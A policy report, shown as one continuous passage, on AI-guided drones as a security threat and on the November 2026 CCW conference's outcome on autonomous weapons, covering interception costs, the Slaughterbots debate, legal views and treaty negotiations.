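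The supply of software was already hard to control in 2018 and is harder to control now. The report expressed hope that the best AI systems might stay on the servers of large companies, where someone could monitor how customers used them. But on 26 May 2026, the website Hugging Face alone hosted 368,944 text-generation models that anyone could download, according to CSIS. Most of these have no bearing on drones, and the count doesn't measure their quality. For drone guidance, it may now be more practical to control the finished modules that companies make for armies, because buyers need little expertise to use them.

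Controls on users depend on knowing who is flying. Rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan require manufacturers to include features such as remote identification, which broadcasts a drone's identity and position. These features help the police find a hobbyist who has strayed, but do much less against someone who switches them off or builds a drone at home. Drones intruded on 100 military installations in the United States about 350 times in 2024, and the authorities could not identify the operators despite weeks of investigation.

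Governments have done the most on legal powers to stop drones. Britain gave its police new powers in 2021, after drones disrupted Gatwick Airport in 2018. The US Safer Skies Act of December 2025 lets state and local police bring down drones to protect certain sites. They previously had much less authority to do this. Germany is preparing to let its armed forces bring down drones over critical infrastructure at home. Australia still bans jammers, with narrow exceptions. There is good reason for caution, since a falling drone can injure people.

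Explosives are probably the most effective point of control in peaceful countries, because anybody can buy a drone but not explosives. In November 2025, counter-terrorism police in Queensland, Australia, arrested seven people who had 20 kilograms of explosive material and a bomb mounted on a drone. Access to explosives may also explain much of the difference between Colombia or Mali and the rich countries where plots keep failing. AI could weaken this control by giving people instructions. According to CSIS, Indian investigators reportedly allege that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn about making explosives.

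### What it costs to stop a drone

Physical defences, the remaining point of control, have to be affordable as well as effective. The cost-exchange ratio, which is the defender's cost divided by the attacker's, measures their affordability. If each interceptor costs *c* and hits with probability *p*, a defender who keeps firing until one hits spends *c*/*p* on average.

The prices below are invented round numbers, chosen to show how the ratio behaves.

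| Interceptor | Chance of a hit | Attacking drone | Average spent per drone stopped | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missile, $1,000,000 | 80% | Long-range, $50,000 | $1,250,000 | 25 |
| Interceptor drone, $5,000 | 50% | Long-range, $50,000 | $10,000 | 0.2 |
| Interceptor drone, $5,000 | 50% | FPV, $500 | $10,000 | 20 |

Interceptor drones miss more often than missiles but still cost far less per successful interception, which is why armies want them. They are poor value against FPV drones, however, so cheap interceptors can correct the cost ratio for long-range attacks but leave it unfavourable to defenders at the front.

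The cost ratio also leaves out the value of what the defender is protecting. Spending $1,250,000 to stop a $50,000 drone is sensible if the drone would otherwise destroy a power station. The defender is in trouble if the attacker can afford to repeat the attack and the defender can't afford to keep stopping it, or if the interceptors run out. About 25 drones flew at Gao, about four times the roughly six interceptors that a site with a good integrated defence keeps ready in Lyammouri and Milnes's simulation.

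Ukraine has more practice at defending against drones than almost anyone. By September 2026 it was shooting down 55% of Russia's jet-powered drones, according to *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026). At that rate Russia has to launch about 2.2 jet drones for each one that gets through (1 divided by 0.45). If Ukraine shot down 90%, Russia would have to launch ten. Defences that let many drones through can therefore still make attacks much more expensive, and each extra percentage point shot down raises the cost by more than the one before.

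Russia can respond by building more. President Zelenskyy said internal Russian documents showed planned 2027 spending on jet drones and loitering munitions (drones that can circle before they strike). Zoria's headline puts that spending at $12 billion. Ukraine's 55% interception rate also covers only jet drones, which are faster and presumably harder to catch than propeller-driven ones.

Brundage and colleagues predicted that the gap between attack and defence would grow in the near term. Ukraine's record is mixed. Eight years after the prediction, nearly half the jet drones still get through, but a country that invests heavily can evidently catch up to some extent. AI also helps defenders, as CSIS notes, for example by detecting drones by sound and intercepting them cheaply.

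In the Sahel the prediction has held up much better. Lyammouri and Milnes found that counter-drone defences engaged the attackers in only 10 of the 245 incidents, or 4%. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because a drone that soldiers jam before it reaches them may go unrecorded. But attackers got into all of the bases that armies had spent most on, and no counter-drone system engaged them. In much of the Sahel, military bases are exposed, although the 2018 report expected them to be well protected and crowded public places to be exposed.

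In the simulation, integrated defences cut expected losses by 48 to 89%, depending on the kind of site. Pipelines gain least, since equipment at the pumping stations cannot protect the pipe between them. One cheap measure, giving soldiers smoke grenades and training them to hide behind the smoke, cut expected casualties by 17 to 25%. These results come from a model that Lyammouri and Milnes built partly on Ukrainian training data, so the ranking of the measures is more trustworthy than the percentages.

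Counter-drone equipment gives civilians in countries at peace very little protection. Paterson and Khalil point out that each system covers a small area and needs constant monitoring, and no government can put one at every market, school and stadium. A law like the Safer Skies Act allows a police force to stop a drone, but the force still has to own the equipment and have it in the right place on the right day. So far, attackers have made less use of this weakness than the 2018 report warned they might. In Colombia most drone attacks have targeted police, soldiers and rival groups, and 69% of the incidents in the Sahel data were attacks on fixed installations such as bases and militia camps. The people at the Phoenix parade were safe because the police arrested the attacker beforehand.

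## The Slaughterbots film and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

In November 2017, three months before Brundage and colleagues published their report, a short film called *Slaughterbots* appeared online. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made it with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. They wanted a treaty against autonomous weapons, and they showed the film in Geneva to diplomats discussing one.

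The film opens with an executive on stage, presenting a palm-sized drone that recognises a person's face and kills them with a small explosive charge. He tells the audience that $25 million buys enough of them to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder senators from one party, and later students who had shared a political video. Russell appears at the end to warn that the technology already exists in separate pieces.

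The argument behind the story has four premises:

1. A weapon that selects its own targets needs no operator, so the number of people an attacker can kill depends on how many weapons the attacker can buy.
2. If companies make such weapons cheaply and in large numbers, some will reach people who want to kill civilians.
3. No defence can protect a whole population from them.
4. A treaty would stop armies and companies from making them in large numbers.

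If these premises are true, governments should ban the weapons. The film is almost entirely about the first two and mostly assumes the other two.

### Scharre's objections and the reply

Paul Scharre helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and co-wrote the 2018 report. In December 2017 he published *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"* in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He agreed that someone could build a drone like the one in the film, but thought the mass killings it showed were far-fetched. Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied the next month.

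Scharre doubted that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, because armies wanted small drones for fighting other armies. Russell and his co-authors answered that the buyer's purpose matters little, because a weapon that can kill many soldiers without supervision can also kill many civilians. Armies have since bought small attack drones by the million, which supports Russell on quantity. But people still pilot most of them, and no government is known to have stockpiled them to kill large numbers of civilians.

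He also expected defenders to adapt, as they have to other weapons. The reply was that nets and jammers might protect a base, but nobody can live behind them permanently. Both arguments have turned out to be partly right. Ukraine has become much better at shooting drones down, but no country has a defence that covers ordinary streets.

Another objection was that governments generally keep military weapons away from terrorists. Russell and his co-authors replied that governments have failed to control some weapons, such as assault rifles. Hundreds of armed groups have since got their drones from shops, which makes this dispute partly irrelevant, but it still matters for the guidance modules that companies make for armies.

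Scharre's last doubt was whether terrorists could organise a co-ordinated attack with thousands of drones. Russell's side replied that autonomy removes much of the organising, and that an attack far smaller than the film's would still be terrible. The largest attack in the Sahel data used about 25 drones, so nothing on the film's scale has happened. But people seem to have piloted those drones, so the data is only weak evidence about what autonomy would make possible.

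The two sides argued least about the first premise, that once weapons need no operators, the number of people an attacker can kill grows with the attacker's budget. There is still little evidence on this. Guidance software has made operators in Ukraine more effective, but nobody has publicly shown one person using it to run a hundred attacks.

Scharre argued that a treaty banning these weapons would not stop terrorists from building crude versions, or restrain a government already willing to massacre civilians. Russell and his co-authors accepted that a treaty would not stop every amateur, but they wanted it to prevent industrial production, as the bans on chemical and biological weapons have largely done. This is probably their best argument, but it applies far more to purpose-built weapons than to a commercial drone with new software.

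### Three views of the law

Governments broadly agree that international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, take precautions, and refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. Governments disagree about whether these rules are enough.

Supporters of a "two-tier" approach want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC would ban weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects the user cannot predict. It would allow the others only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be full of civilians by the afternoon, whereas a tank remains a tank. (Some governments use "two-tier" more narrowly and would ban only weapons that cannot be used lawfully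 anyway.)

The ICRC's version would have made the Zaporizhzhia strike easy to judge. Propane tanks at a petrol station are not military by nature, so sending a drone to select one as a target would be illegal whatever the station was being used for. Under existing law, lawyers first have to ask whether the station was a military objective at the time.

Other governments consider existing law sufficient. Turkey stated this position unusually clearly at the UN expert group in September 2026, according to the UN's automatic transcript. Its delegate said that the group's text created no new obligations, that its references to human control set no new legal standard, and that the work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. Turkey was still willing to accept the text, which shows that a state may have to concede very little to join a consensus.

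A third view, which the United States combines with the second, is that suitable use of autonomous functions can make war less dangerous for civilians. The United States argued this in a working paper of 4 November 2026, and also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It preferred a non-binding document, which governments could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. This account of the paper comes from *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

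**Accountability.** Supporters of new rules argue that autonomy creates a gap in criminal responsibility. A war-crimes conviction usually requires intent or knowledge, and a commander may not have known what the software would select. Opponents answer that the state remains responsible for its weapons, and that a commander who releases a weapon without understanding it is already at fault. Under the expert group's text, responsibility cannot pass to a machine, but a prosecutor would still have to prove what a particular person knew. Records could help. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned a lot from the drone's unencrypted computer, and a treaty could require weapons to keep such records.

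The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a serious risk of unlawfully killing civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The best counterargument is that these weapons should be compared with real soldiers, who get tired and frightened and sometimes take revenge. A machine has no life to protect, so it could hold its fire when unsure.

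To show that autonomy protects civilians, its supporters would need error rates for target selection in realistic conditions, including how often the software fails to recognize a surrender. No army seems to have published any. The success rates from Ukraine measure how often a drone reaches its target, not whether the target was the right person. Precision is therefore a better argument for terminal guidance, where a person has already chosen the target, than for letting the machine choose.

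The strongest argument against a treaty is that compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but the difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be a few lines of code. Ukraine's Bumblebee drone can already work either way. Turkey also insisted that nothing in the expert group's text should require states to share source code or training data, which software inspectors would want to see.

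Supporters can reply that a treaty may be useful even if compliance can't be fully verified. The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons has no inspectors, yet armies have not adopted those weapons. Some violations would also leave physical evidence, such as a drone with a target-selection program and no antenna. The comparison with lasers is imperfect, because armies had little need to blind people permanently, whereas jamming gives them a strong reason to want autonomous weapons.

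### American policy

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban them or require a person to approve every strike. The judgement may consist of deciding where, when and against what kinds of target to release the weapon.

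The directive requires senior officials to approve a weapon before development and again before use in the field, unless the weapon is exempt. The exemptions include some systems that defend bases and ships under human supervision. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. The directive imposes real checks, but a later administration can rewrite them without asking Congress or any other country.

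The United States is meanwhile preparing to use more of these weapons. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

### From 2014 to the review conference

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with 128 parties. The treaty is a framework to which governments add protocols on particular weapons. The most recent protocol, from 2003, covers explosives left behind after wars.

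Governments began informal discussions of autonomous weapons in 2014. Two years later they agreed to set up the Group of Governmental Experts, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records, and it has met regularly since 2017. Its mandates have changed slowly:

| Decision | What the group was to produce |
| --- | --- |
| December 2021 | "Possible measures" |
| November 2023 | "A set of elements of an instrument" |
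| November 2026 | "An instrument" |

All three mandates require consensus. The 2021 mandate already used the verb "elaborate" (quoted in United Nations, 2022). The 2023 mandate used "formulate" instead and added that the group should not prejudge the nature of the instrument (quoted in United Nations, 2025).

The UN General Assembly decides by majority and has moved faster than the CCW. In December 2023 it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. A year later 166 countries supported another, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations", by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. The United States and Israel joined the three earlier opponents, and China abstained.

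The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty. The resolution calls for negotiations on "an instrument", so a government that prefers voluntary guidelines could also vote for it. A better measure is the number of countries that have endorsed the expert group's text as a basis for negotiations. That number rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

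The group adopted the text by consensus on 4 September 2026. It tells states to keep autonomous weapons under a responsible chain of command, to limit their targets and the area and duration of their use, and to make it possible to deactivate them where feasible. It also asks for safeguards against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too much.

The group dropped some proposed limits to reach consensus. Earlier drafts restricted the weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, but the group had removed that rule by August. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC later complained that the group had mostly restated general principles, and that the final text left out a ban on unpredictable weapons despite wide support for one.

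### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted it to start treaty negotiations at once, with a draft protocol ready within a year. They argued that negotiators could settle the remaining disagreements during the talks. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed a slower timetable (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The table compares these proposals with the American one and with the outcome.

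| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven countries | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | Instrument of undecided legal nature | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The conference ran into a dispute over observers before it reached any of this. The European Union has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia wanted observers confined to the end of the day, with a guarantee that the session would stop if any country complained that they had broken Russia's conditions. Two smaller CCW meetings had collapsed over this the week before, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons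 treaty* (Løvold, 2026). Although the United States sided with Russia on some other issues, it objected to these conditions.

Russia then blocked the agenda on the first day. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and delegates negotiated informally behind closed doors.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the most detailed account of those negotiations. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and some of what he reports comes from informal conversations outside the meetings. He reports that a clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week, but that by Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark wording that delegates have not agreed on.

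On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", then a protocol again, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions. An hour later the negotiators announced a deal.

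The change of verb may matter less than it seems, because the General Assembly also used "elaborate" when it set up the committee that wrote the UN's cybercrime convention, a binding treaty. The more serious loss is that the mandate no longer includes a promise of a protocol or prohibitions.

According to 日本時事新聞, the adopted document gives the experts two years to write an instrument that sets out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. They must also consider whether that law needs further development. Their report will recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group next meets on 1 March 2027.

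Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be seen as falling short, according to the Associated Press. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The talks have made some progress, since the experts must now write the instrument itself instead of listing its possible contents. But they must also adopt their report by consensus, so any one country can block a recommendation for a binding protocol in 2028.

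Press accounts differ on which countries were to blame. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel. Stanciuc cites two EU diplomats who told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey were also to blame. The adopted document does not identify the countries that objected.

The evidence is strongest for Russia, which several outlets say blocked negotiations, and for the United States, which argued in writing against binding rules. Turkey's position is also on record. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it wanted effective rules instead of legally binding ones, which is consistent with the diplomats' account but doesn't prove what its delegates did in November. The two unnamed diplomats are the only sources for the claims about Britain and South Korea.

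### How consensus shaped the result

Deciding by consensus gives the most power to countries that are content with no agreement. If the conference had failed, there would still have been no binding rules on autonomous weapons, which is roughly what Russia wanted. The countries that wanted a treaty would have lost even the expert group. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that these countries softened their position in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

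There are still good reasons to seek consensus. Japan's government argued in 2024 that rules need the participation of the countries with the most advanced technology. A treaty binds only the countries that join it, so one without Russia, the United States and China would not cover many of the most important weapons.

Treaty supporters could still negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Grete Herlofson, who heads the Norwegian Red Cross, has urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process modelled on the treaties against anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). Willing governments negotiated both without waiting for the major military powers. The General Assembly could also start negotiations by majority vote. It adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus.

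Such a treaty could stop its members from making or transferring the banned weapons, and put pressure on companies in other countries that depend on members' parts or money. It could also help the CCW talks by making a threat to leave the CCW more credible. However, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn from the mine ban, a model for such a treaty, because they fear Russia. Countries that face an enemy with autonomous weapons may be just as reluctant to give up their own.

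A treaty would reach non-state actors mostly through states. It could require governments to criminalize private possession, guard their stocks and control exports of finished guidance modules. A CCW protocol could also bind armed groups directly in countries that accept a 2001 amendment extending the convention to both sides in civil wars. An insurgent group is unlikely to obey for that reason alone, but a court could use the rule against a captured commander. The treaty would do least to stop a lone attacker who installs freely available software on a shop-bought drone.
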